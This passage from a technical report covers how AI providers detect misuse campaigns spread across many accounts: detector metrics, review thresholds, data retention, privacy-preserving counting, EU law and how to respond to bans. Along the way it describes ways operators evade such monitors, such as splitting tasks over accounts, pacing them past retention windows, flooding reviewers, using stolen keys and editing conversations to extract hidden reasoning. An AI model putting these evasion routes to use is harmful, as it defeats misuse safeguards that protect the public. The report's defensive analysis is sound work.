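Recall is uncertain for the same reason. Brown and colleagues used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic but the same attacks. With 50 tasks, a measured recall of 66% could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction. Comparisons between two monitors are somewhat more reliable when both are tested on these tasks, since the easy and hard cases are the same for both.

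### What to report

The most useful single measure is recall at a fixed review budget, such as the share of campaigns the detector finds if people can review 60 clusters a month. AUC is a poor substitute because it covers every possible threshold, including many that no provider would use. In Egler and colleagues' tests, an agent that could only read the training data had a higher AUC than one with all the tools (0.849 against 0.811), but the agent with all the tools caught more than twice as many attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

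Time to detection should be measured up to the point when someone acts on the alarm. If an alarm waits five days for a reviewer, the campaign's operator has five more days. The results should list missed campaigns separately.

A test should also record how much harm the operator could do before the alarm. Brown and colleagues labelled the stages of their hacking attacks. An ordinary monitor typically caught an attack split up within one conversation while the attacker was still gaining access, but an attack spread over several accounts could complete essentially the whole break-in before it was caught. For other kinds of misuse, the provider could count how many of the necessary capabilities the operator had already obtained. Recall doesn't measure this, since two detectors can both have 80% recall even if one raises the alarm after the operator has two of five capabilities and the other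 after all five.

### Attackers who adapt

Cárdenas and colleagues argue that most methods for evaluating detectors come from fields without an adversary. They recommend judging a detector by its results against the worst type of attack, because an intruder will look for the assumptions the detector relies on and break them.

Suppose detector A catches 90% of three types of attack and 10% of a fourth, and detector B catches 60% of all four. If the types are equally common, A has the better average, 70% against 60%. Once operators discover the fourth type and switch to it, A catches 10% of attacks and B still catches 60%.

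To find that fourth type before operators do, the provider needs people to try to beat the detector. Brown and colleagues let their red-teamers see the monitor's scores and clusters, which is a good way to find faults quickly. A second group should see only which requests the provider refuses and which accounts it closes, as a real operator would. This group's success rate is a better guide to recall in practice. After each repair, the provider should rerun the old attacks and bring in some people who haven't worked on earlier versions, since a team that knows the old faults may keep testing for them.

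### Choosing a threshold from review capacity

McHugh shows how to calculate the highest acceptable false positive rate from the number of alarms people can handle. Lincoln Laboratory had set a limit of 100 alarms a day. If a detector makes a million decisions a day and up to five of its alarms are real, 95 can be false, which allows a false positive rate of 0.0095%. If traffic doubles with the same number of staff, the rate has to halve.

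Suppose a provider checks 50,000 clusters a month, ten of them hostile. Its two reviewers each work 20 days a month and review three clusters every two days, so together they can review 60 clusters a month.

| Lowest score that triggers a review | Hostile clusters flagged | Harmless clusters flagged | Reviews | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| 8 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |
| 7 | 8 | 50 | 58 | 14% |
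| 6 | 9 | 250 | 259 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1% |

The provider should choose a threshold of 7. A threshold of 9 has much better precision, but it would leave the reviewers idle for most of the month while seven campaigns continued.

The table can also help a provider decide whether to hire more reviewers. Suppose a review costs $300. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 7 takes 38 more reviews and finds three more campaigns, at $3,800 per campaign. Lowering it from 7 to 6 takes 201 more reviews and finds only one more, for about $60,000. That may be well worth it if the campaign involves a biological weapon, but probably isn't if it involves spam. The provider could therefore set different thresholds for different kinds of harm. It should also consider the privacy of the 200 additional harmless groups whose activity reviewers would read.

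The scores don't have to be probabilities for this to work, and reviewers shouldn't read them as probabilities. At a meeting about the 1999 tests, someone suggested that a detector should report 50% confidence if it had matched two steps of a four-step attack. McHugh objected that matching half of a pattern doesn't make an attack 50% likely. Similarly, obtaining three of the five capabilities needed for an attack doesn't make a user 60% likely to be an attacker.

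Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is expensive, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. Suppose the provider in the table reviews a cluster only after two alarms in different weeks. If the alarms were independent, precision would rise from 14% to about 99%, and recall would fall from 80% to 64%. But they won't be independent, because whatever makes a university class look suspicious one week will often still be there the next. Waiting also gives a real operator another week to work.

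An operator could deliberately use up a fixed review budget by creating 60 obviously suspicious clusters, enough to fill the reviewers' whole month. Grouping similar alarms would help, and so would reserving some reviews for randomly chosen alarms. Axelsson mentions an older form of this trick from a 1948 source, which is to attack a guarded building during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

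### From 100 to 1 to much rarer attacks

Brown and colleagues' hardest test had 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. On a large platform, the ratio could easily be 100,000 to 1. If the monitor caught campaigns and refused harmless conversations at the same rates as in the test, it would refuse something in about 400,000 harmless conversations while catching 33 campaigns out of 50, or roughly 12,000 for each campaign caught.

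This calculation is sound for a monitor that judges each conversation alone, because the monitor's recall and false positive rate don't depend on how much other traffic there is, as long as the traffic is of the same kind. The provider can test such a monitor with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, then use Bayes' rule to calculate its precision at any base rate.

A monitor that groups requests is different because it also evaluates the other traffic in its clusters. Its recall and false positive rate can both change with scale, so neither carries over from one scale to another. To get back to 400 false alarms at 100,000 to 1, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.0015%, and Brown and colleagues don't report recall at any false positive rate close to that.

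The provider can test how recall changes with traffic volume by adding the same campaigns to increasing amounts of traffic, say at ratios of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to 1, and plotting recall for a fixed number of alarms. If recall drops at each step, it will probably be lower still on the full platform.

The provider may not need to process all its traffic for this test. A hacking campaign is hard to detect mainly because of other requests about hacking, so a million extra conversations about cooking make little difference. The provider could keep all the traffic on subjects close to the test campaigns and a random 1% of the organisations working on everything else, counting each false alarm from that 1% as 100. The total would be approximate, because a few false alarms in the small sample would change it a lot.

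### Running silently and looking for misses

Before the detector can restrict anyone, the provider should run it on live traffic for some weeks and only record its alarms. If the provider expected 58 alarms a month from testing and the detector raises 400, the test traffic probably lacked some common kind of harmless group. Reviewers can check a sample of the 400 to identify it. They should still be able to act on serious cases, because real campaigns can occur during the trial.

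Running the detector silently measures false alarms well but provides little information about recall. Checking random unflagged clusters for missed campaigns is impractical. In the example above, the detector missed two campaigns among nearly 50,000 clusters, so a reviewer would find about one per 25,000 clusters opened. Reviewing clusters that scored just below the threshold is more productive, but it finds only near misses.

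A better way to measure recall is to plant imitation campaigns on the live platform. Staff or contractors run them from new accounts, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous parts, and the reviewers don't know which campaigns are planted. If the detector finds 16 of 20, the estimated recall is 80%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 94%. The estimate covers only the kinds of campaign the testers thought of.

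Other providers, the police, researchers and victims sometimes discover campaigns independently, and their reports can reveal other kinds. If they report ten in a year and the detector had already flagged six of them, its recall is probably about 60%. If the detector found 24 real campaigns that year, the estimated total is 24 ÷ 0.6, or 40. The provider knows of 28 of those (24 from the detector and four more from the reports), which leaves about 12 that nobody has found.

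Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. The method assumes the two catches are independent. But large, careless campaigns are easier for everyone to notice, so the detector and the outside reports will tend to find the same ones, and the true number of missed campaigns is probably higher than 12.

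## Limiting what is collected about ordinary users

Nearly everything a detector stores is about people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, 100 of a million accounts were hostile, so a provider that keeps everyone's prompts keeps those of 9,999 harmless accounts for each hostile one. It could keep much less and still detect many campaigns, but small campaigns are usually the first it would miss.

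### What each method has to keep

The periods in this table are rough judgements.

| Method | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Account linking | Network addresses, cards, devices and login times | Months, because operators replace banned accounts |
| Counting repeated patterns | Counts and a secret seed | A day to a month |
| Comparing fine-tuning jobs | Fingerprints of files, settings, test results and finished models | Months, because a rejected file may return |
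| Grouping related requests | Embeddings or text, with suspicion scores | Weeks |
| Capability inventory | A few bits per account | Weeks to months |
| Reviewing an alarm | Prompts and answers from the flagged accounts | Until the decision is final |

Only the last method always needs people to read the text. For a capability inventory, a model reads each answer once, and the provider can then delete the answer. But the small record that remains can still be sensitive. A leaked note that an account holds four of the five parts of a phishing attack could hurt the account's owner more than most leaked prompts would, especially if the note is wrong.

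A provider that has to store text can remove personal details first. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and masks them. Masking can make a split task harder to detect, because a target's name may be the only thing that connects two of its parts. Replacing each name with the same code each time it appears would keep that connection.

### How long providers keep data now

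OpenAI keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs can contain prompts, answers and the results of automatic checks. In 2025, Google's documentation for the Gemini API listed a retention period of 55 days.

Anthropic's retention terms depend on the model. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API prompts and answers within 30 days. *API and data retention* says that Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default, except for the strongest models. The two statements are compatible, but a safety team can't count on having a month of text from the other models. If automated systems flag a conversation for breaking the rules, Anthropic can keep it for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to flagged consumer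 chats.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts to its strongest models, and their answers, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, including Claude Fable 5.2. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company wants to catch attackers who, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag. A tamper-proof log records each time they do.

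Keeping logs for 30 days is enough to detect a fast campaign but not a slow one. If an operator asks for one part of a five-part task every 12 days, the whole task takes 48 days, and the log never holds more than three of the parts at once. The provider could keep the capability inventory for longer than the text, but this would cause more false alarms.

### What zero-retention contracts hide

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing the request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer such contracts to customers they approve.

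Under zero retention, the provider still checks each request as it arrives. It can also keep some account information, since OpenAI's terms treat billing details, usage statistics and account profiles as separate from customer content. The provider should therefore still be able to link accounts by payment or timing. But it can no longer compare today's text with last week's, so it can't recognise a split task or reread earlier requests after an alarm. Anthropic can keep flagged content even from zero-retention customers, but the parts of a split task are unlikely to be flagged.

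A provider could in principle add a request to a sketch while the text is still in memory, then discard the text. Whether a contract permits this depends on its wording. Anthropic promises not to store "prompts or responses", which does not rule out storing a count, but a customer who paid for zero retention might reasonably object.

An operator with throwaway accounts is unlikely to get a zero-retention contract, because the provider has to approve each contract. Stealing an API key is a more plausible way to avoid retention, since a thief who uses a bank's key also gets the bank's privacy terms.

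Fine-tuning is less affected because OpenAI excludes jobs and uploaded files from zero retention and keeps them until the customer deletes them. But an operator can delete a file after a failed attempt, so the provider would need to keep its own fingerprint of each rejected file.

### Leaving the data with the customer

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's 30-day rule made it hard for businesses to use the models with sensitive information. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September, and it was in public beta by late November. In the meantime, Anthropic is letting some eligible customers use Fable with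 zero retention for their own internal applications.

In both systems, the customer can keep prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, where the provider's software scans them for patterns across requests. The systems differ mainly in who is alerted to a problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a signal that gives OpenAI the type and severity of the activity without any text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes alerts that go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that these alerts contain no prompts or answers.

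This works well when the customer is honest and the threat is a thief, a rogue employee or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. It works much less well when the customer is running the attempt, because the customer would then hold the evidence and might receive the alert. Anthropic's ordinary enforcement systems still cover all traffic, but they would have to catch that customer without a human reading the stored conversations.

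Neither company's announcement explains how the software would match activity between different customers. Both mention misuse spread over several accounts, but a single customer can have many accounts. If an operator sends six parts of a task through keys stolen from six customers, each customer's storage holds only one part.

The length of the monitoring window also matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed it, so outsiders can't work out how slowly an attacker would have to go to avoid detection. Keeping it secret makes sense because attackers can't work this out either.

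Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks OpenAI's design for detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data is feasible, but that verifying an alert is the hard part because the provider can't look at what caused it.

### Hashes, sketches and embeddings

Providers can also store keyed hashes of identifiers instead of the identifiers themselves. A keyed hash combines an identifier with a secret key before hashing it. The same payment card always gives the same code, so providers can still match two accounts that share it, but a thief who steals the codes without the key can't recover the card numbers. An ordinary hash is much weaker because a thief can hash possible identifiers until one matches. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, the older format that most networks still use, and one graphics card can hash all of them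 in seconds.

If the provider changes the key every month and destroys the old one, old codes no longer match anything. However, an operator who returns with the same card the next month will look like a new customer. The provider can avoid this for confirmed attackers by hashing their cards again with the new key before it destroys the old one.

A count-min sketch can reveal what users sent, even though it contains only counters. Anyone who has the sketch and its seed can hash a guessed prompt and look up its counters. If any of them is zero, nobody sent that prompt; otherwise, somebody may have.

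The fuller the table, the less this reveals. In the earlier example, 100 million requests shared 271,829 columns, so other traffic would hide a single prompt. But if the provider used the same table for one company's 10,000 requests, the chance that all seven counters for an unsent prompt were above zero would be only about one in ten billion. A lookup would then confirm or rule out almost any guess. The attacker would still have to guess the exact text, which is hard for a long letter but easy for a standard form with one person's name in it.

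Embeddings can reveal the text they were made from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to draft the hidden text, embed the draft, and revise it to bring its embedding closer to the target. After several rounds, the model recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly 25 words) exactly. It also recovered 89% of the full names in a set of clinical notes. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings made the attack much less accurate and barely affected searches, though an attacker who knew about the noise might do better.

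A provider that stores embeddings should protect them as carefully as prompts. Storing only a short SimHash key reveals less, but makes it harder to distinguish requests with similar purposes from those that only share a subject.

### Showing staff only large groups

Another approach is to let software read everything but limit what people see. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this:

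1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. The system groups similar summaries, using embeddings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without personal details.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for anything private before analysts see them.

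Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts using Claude to write search-engine spam. The pattern across accounts broke the rules, though no single conversation did. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations. It limits access to authorised staff and excludes some organisations with zero-retention agreements.

The minimum group size determines which campaigns analysts can see. With a minimum of 50 accounts, they could see OpenAI's July case, with its 4,000 users, but not the 29 accounts that produced fake news in Bangladesh. Lowering the minimum to 20 would reveal the Bangladesh campaign only if the system put those accounts in their own group. If it put them in a larger group about political writing, the group's description probably wouldn't mention them.

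Counting accounts also protects privacy less than counting people would. A customer with 60 accounts could be the only customer in a group of "at least 50" accounts, and analysts would then be reading a description of that one customer's work.

### Adding noise to counts

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what an analyst already knows. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). The provider adds random noise to its counts so that removing any one account changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7, and an analyst who was 50% sure that an account had contributed to the counts could become at most 73% sure after seeing them.

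Suppose an account may add one to at most 10 pattern counts a day. The most it can change all the counts together is 10. With Laplace noise, the provider divides that number by ε to get the scale of the noise:

scale = 10 / ε = 10

The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 14, and the chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/10).

A pattern shared by 4,000 accounts is still easy to detect despite the noise, which has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of shifting the count by more than 100. But a pattern shared by five accounts can't be distinguished from noise, because noise alone would give about 30% of unused patterns a count of five or more.

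The provider also has to search through many patterns. With a fixed list of 100 million possible keys, noise would push the count for about one unused key a day above 177 accounts. So the provider would have to ignore any pattern with fewer than about 180 accounts, or spend time investigating noise.

Daily reports make this harder because privacy losses add up. Thirty daily reports with ε = 1 have a total ε of up to 30, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the monthly total at 1, each day's ε has to be 1/30, which raises the scale of the noise to 300 and its standard deviation to about 424. The provider could still recognise a pattern with 4,000 accounts if it knew which key to check. If it searched all 100 million keys, noise alone would give about 80 unused keys a count of 4,000 or more each day.

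The ε here has nothing to do with the ε in the count-min sketch.

| | Sketch ε | Privacy ε |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Error, as a share of all requests | How much one account can affect the results |
| Value in the examples | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Effect of a smaller value | More accurate, but needs more memory | More private, but less accurate |

Publishing a whole sketch with this guarantee requires more noise. Each pattern changes one counter in each of seven rows, so an account that contributes to 10 patterns can change the table's counters by a total of 70, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 99.

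Differential privacy works well for figures shared outside the safety team, such as public statistics or reports to other companies. It's a poor fit inside the detector, where it would hide hostile and honest accounts equally. Even when a noisy count reveals a campaign, it doesn't identify the accounts involved, so the provider still needs logs to act on.

### Counting items that nobody can read

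Private heavy-hitter protocols find common items without revealing the rare ones. *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (Boneh, Boyle and colleagues, 2021) describes one called Poplar. Each participant splits its item into two pieces, neither of which reveals the item alone, and sends them to two servers run by different organisations. Together the servers can count how many items start with a given sequence of bits. They extend only the sequences that enough participants share, until they have the complete common items. In a test with 400,000 participants, this took a little under an hour. Privacy fails if the two organisations combine the pieces they receive.

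*STAR* (Davidson, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) describes a more efficient method. Each participant encrypts its item with a key derived from that item, and attaches one share of the key. Once k participants have sent the same item, the main server has enough shares to rebuild the key and read the item. A second server helps create the keys so that the main server can't decrypt reports simply by guessing items. The main server can still see which encrypted reports match, even when it can't read them.

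On an ordinary API, these protocols would add less protection, since the provider has to read each prompt to answer it. They could be more useful when customers hold the data. Each customer's monitoring software could submit fingerprints of mildly suspicious requests, and the provider would learn only those that at least five customers had in common. This would expose an operator who used one template through six stolen keys, but not one who sent a different part of a task through each key. Somebody who controlled four customers could also exploit the threshold by submitting a guess to find out whether a fifth had sent the same thing.

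Confidential computing is more flexible. The provider runs the detector inside protected hardware that keeps staff out, and customers can use remote attestation to check which program is running. The detector could compare text from many customers and release only its alarms, so in principle detection would suffer very little. But engineers couldn't read the text behind false alarms to find out what caused them, and any software update would change the program that customers had checked. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

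### Comparing indicators between companies

When a campaign spreads over several providers, private set intersection lets two companies find the indicators they have in common, such as email addresses or card fingerprints, without showing each other the rest. In one common version:

1. Both companies convert each indicator x into a number, H(x), in the same way.
2. One company raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the other raises its own to a secret power b, using arithmetic that makes the powers hard to undo. They exchange the results.
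3. Each company raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
4. They compare the two lists. A shared indicator gives the same number in both, because H(x)^(ab) = H(x)^(ba).

This finds only exact matches, so an address with one changed letter won't appear. To match near-copies of a prompt, the companies can use MinHash keys as the indicators, but then they have to share a seed. If the seed leaked from either company, operators could learn how to avoid detection at both.

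When companies compare lists of indicators, a dishonest participant could fill its list with guesses, such as the email addresses of people it suspects are a competitor's customers. Limiting the size of the lists would help. The companies should also include only indicators from confirmed campaigns, since matching two full customer lists would mostly identify people who use both services.

### What the law requires

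The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Under Recital 26, this includes data that somebody could link to a person by using additional information, so a provider that hashes its customers' card numbers and keeps the key still holds personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that such data isn't always personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. Companies that compare indicators will find it hard to rely on this ruling, because they compare them to recognise the same customer.

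A provider also needs a legal basis for the monitoring. The most likely one is Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which permits processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the person's interests or rights outweigh it. Recitals 47 and 49 name fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, and preventing help with weapons is probably at least as strong a reason. Showing necessity is harder, because a provider that could find the same campaigns with counts would struggle to justify keeping everyone's text. Article 5 also requires the provider to collect only the personal data it needs and to delete or anonymize that data once it is no longer needed.

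Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Losing a free account may not be significant enough, but losing API access that a business depends on could be. Having a human sign off may not take a decision outside Article 22. In its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on it.

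The number of bans makes human review difficult. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Software almost certainly made most of those decisions. Many of the accounts were probably throwaways, but if one ban in 1,000 was wrong, more than 11,000 accounts were closed by mistake.

Anthropic describes itself as a data processor for its API, which under Article 28 of the GDPR means that it handles business customers' personal data on their documented instructions. A processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data takes on the legal duties of a controller for that use. Comparing a customer's traffic with other customers' traffic is harder to describe as a service to that customer than monitoring it for stolen keys, so the contract needs to cover such comparisons clearly.

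Some customers must also keep other people's information confidential. For example, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6(c) requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see material such as legal advice and drug-safety reports, and that any reviewer therefore had to be one of their own staff.

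### Whether to watch everyone to find a few

The civil-liberties objection is that monitoring across accounts puts everyone under surveillance to catch very few people. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), when it struck down an EU law that made telecom companies store everyone's communications records for between six months and two years. The law covered people with no connection to serious crime, and the court thought it would make them feel constantly watched. Unlike prompts, those records didn't include the content of messages. However, the judgment concerned a legal obligation, not a company's decision to monitor its own service.

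People who feel watched may also stop asking legitimate questions. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, even though readers had no reason to think that looking up those subjects was illegal. A nurse asking about poisons or a student asking about malware might be similarly cautious if they knew that a model was comparing their questions with other users' questions.

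Wrongly linking accounts adds to the harm and spreads it unevenly. Students, people in shared housing and customers of mobile networks that put thousands of users behind one address are more likely to look connected to someone else. They may have no way to find out that a stranger's behaviour caused their ban. Large businesses can negotiate their terms, but zero data retention never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

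Supporters of monitoring answer that the alternatives could be worse for ordinary users. If a provider can't detect misuse across accounts, it can demand identity documents from everybody, refuse more requests, or sell its strongest models only to vetted customers. Anthropic already limits Mythos 5.2 to approved partners. Identity checks would collect more revealing data than a table of hashed counts and shut out people without suitable documents. Refusing more requests would most affect the nurse and the student.

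Supporters can also fairly argue that an initial check by software that reads a prompt and discards it intrudes much less than a person reading it. The argument is weaker for a stored log, which a court could order the provider to hand over or a hacker could steal.

The case for keeping counts and short-lived fingerprints is stronger than the case against it, because they reveal fairly little about each person and can find large campaigns. Keeping everyone's text for months to find plans shared by five accounts is much harder to justify, since most alarms about such small groups would be false. A provider could reasonably keep counts for everyone, embeddings for a few weeks only for requests that already look suspicious, and full text for longer only after an alarm supported by several kinds of evidence.

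How far to go beyond that depends on how many serious campaigns the extra data would reveal that other methods would miss. OpenAI and Anthropic are best placed to measure this, by running the same detector on their logs with and without the older text. Their published case studies and totals of banned accounts don't provide that number.

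## Acting on an alarm

In the earlier example, a provider that reviews 58 clusters a month finds eight campaigns and 50 groups of innocent customers. Any automatic response to an alarm would therefore mostly affect innocent customers, so the provider should usually start with steps it can reverse, unless waiting a few hours could be dangerous.

### Reviewing the cluster

The provider should first copy the evidence, before the logs expire or the customer deletes a training file. The copy should include the relevant prompts and answers, any fine-tuned model, the links between the accounts, and the version of the detector that raised the alarm. The provider can delete the copy if the reviewer clears the cluster, but it can't undo the loss of privacy once someone has read a customer's prompts. Reviewers should therefore open the text only when summaries and scores aren't enough to reach a decision.

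The reviewer then has to judge whether there is a campaign and which accounts belong to it. Suppose a cluster has 40 accounts and the reviewer is 95% sure it contains a campaign. If it does, 20 of the accounts are each 99% likely to be part of it, and the other 20 are each 60% likely. The chance that an account is hostile is then 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%, in the first group and 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, in the second.

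Banning all 40 would affect about ten innocent customers on average, while banning only the first 20 would affect about one. Most of the second average comes from the 5% chance that there is no campaign and all 20 are innocent, so it is misleading. A second reviewer who looks only for an innocent explanation, such as a university class or a company with many teams, would help catch that case.

The unit also matters. If someone has stolen an API key, the provider should cancel the key and keep the customer's account open.

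### Choosing a response

| Response | Effect on an operator | If the customer is innocent, the provider can | But it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the account down | Delays large campaigns, but hardly affects someone who needs 40 answers | Restore the speed | Give back the lost time |
| Ask for proof of identity | Stops many throwaway accounts, but not stolen ones | Delete the documents | Win back customers who gave up |
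| Hold back a fine-tuned model | Prevents all use of that model | Release the model unchanged | Give back the lost time |
| Block a request | Withholds one answer | Answer it later | Repair an automated task that failed halfway |
| Ban the account | Ends access until the operator gets another account | Reopen the account | Make up for lost business |

None of these steps can take back an answer the operator already has. The provider can correct mistakes more easily with fine-tuning, because it holds the finished model and can withdraw it later. A day's delay does little harm to an honest customer, so the provider can hold back a suspicious model on fairly weak evidence.

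For an inference API, the response should depend on the possible harm as well as the probability of abuse. A 57% chance that an account belongs to a spammer might justify slowing the account down and asking for identification. If an account asks for help with part of a weapon, the provider should block that request at a much lower probability, but still needs stronger evidence to ban the customer.

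Banned customers need enough information to contest the decision. A message saying only that they broke the rules doesn't help someone whose sole connection to an attacker is a shared network. The provider can explain that it linked the account to others seeking malicious software, without revealing how it made the link. The customer could then reply, for example, that they live in student housing where residents share a network. Someone other than the original reviewer should consider the appeal, and the provider should keep the evidence until the appeal is over.

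If an appeal shows that a link was wrong, the provider should recheck everyone else it connected. But the provider shouldn't estimate the error rate from successful appeals, because many wrongly banned customers will go to a competitor instead of appealing.

### Banning at once or watching first

A ban stops an account immediately, but operators often have more accounts or another route ready.

The operator can also learn from a visible block what the provider noticed. If the provider closes only the accounts that used a certain prompt template, the operator knows to stop using that template. Closing the whole network at once, as OpenAI does, leaves no surviving accounts to compare with the banned ones.

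Watching for longer can help the provider find the rest of the network. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which let Anthropic follow the campaign from data collection to launch. Anthropic doesn't say whether it delayed any bans to watch.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts that each collect 100 answers a day. The provider has identified 400 of them and would identify 900 if it watched for five more days. If the provider bans the 400 now and finds no more, the remaining 600 collect 1.8 million answers over the next 30 days. If it waits five days and then bans the 900, the operator collects 500,000 answers in those five days and 250,000 in the other 25, for a total of 750,000.

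That calculation assumes the operator doesn't replace any accounts. If the operator replaces them within hours, watching helps only when the provider learns something that will also identify the new accounts, such as where the operator gets its payment cards.

For safety removal, waiting is usually a bad idea because an operator who needs 40 answers would have them all on the first day. One compromise is to leave the accounts open but block the most dangerous requests. Models refuse requests for many reasons, so the operator learns less from a refusal than from a ban.

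### What a ban costs the operator

Each day, bans cost an operator the price of a replacement account times the number of accounts lost. If that is less than the campaign is worth per day, the operator can afford to continue.

Suppose a campaign is as busy as Alibaba's at its peak, with 3,500 accounts and 3 million exchanges a day. If each answer is worth five cents to the operator after usage fees, the campaign is worth $150,000 a day. Suppose also that a replacement account costs $5. The five-cent value and the $5 price are both invented.

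| Average time before a ban | Accounts lost per day | Daily cost of replacements |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 500 | $2,500 |
| One day | 3,500 | $17,500 |
| Two hours | 42,000 | $210,000 |

The operator would break even if accounts lasted about 2.8 hours. Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's October defences. The average account probably lasted longer.

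Making accounts more expensive works as well as banning them faster. If each account cost $50, replacing 3,500 of them would cost $175,000 a day, which is more than this campaign is worth. The obvious way to raise the price is to tighten verification. Anthropic applied stricter checks to the routes it said operators exploited most often, which include educational accounts, research accounts and startup programmes. Legitimate students and small companies also have to pass these checks.

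Verification does little about stolen keys. Resellers weaken it too, because they can spread the cost of lost accounts over all their customers.

According to 许, Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning. Since 24 September, Anthropic has made failed attempts more expensive by charging for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided that safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. A customer who sends a million harmless requests could still pay for nearly 1,000 blocked by mistake.

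These costs matter much less to someone who wants a small amount of dangerous help. Twenty accounts at $50 each cost $1,000, which wouldn't deter a group that hopes to make millions from ransomware. To stop that group, the provider has to withhold the dangerous answers.

### What OpenAI did after July

In its July case, OpenAI banned the accounts it found, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and expanded its network monitoring. Johnson reports that the company also fixed the bug behind the campaign, which let users extract one conversation's encrypted reasoning in another conversation. Fixing the bug was probably the most useful step, because it also protects against accounts OpenAI hasn't identified.

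The order of events is slightly unclear. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July, but outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability in August. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's November document about distillation, dates the fix for what appears to be the same bug to September. If so, OpenAI relied on bans and other controls for at least a month. These might have stopped the campaign, or some operators might have continued unnoticed.

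### The October results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters quotes the more precise measure, a drop of the same size in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

Anthropic introduced several defences, so the figure doesn't show how much any one of them achieved:

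- **Restrictions on editing.** Claude's reasoning reaches API customers in encrypted blocks, which they send back as a conversation continues. Operators had found that they could expose the reasoning by changing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if those parts have changed. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August on four slightly older models.
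- **Restrictions on moving reasoning.** On some models, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to it, can use that block. An operator therefore can't simply continue the same work from a new account after a ban. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so colleagues can still share their work.
- **A classifier.** A two-stage system looks for attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports a false positive rate below 0.1%.
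- **Bans and costs.** Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, in addition to the usage limits and charges described above.

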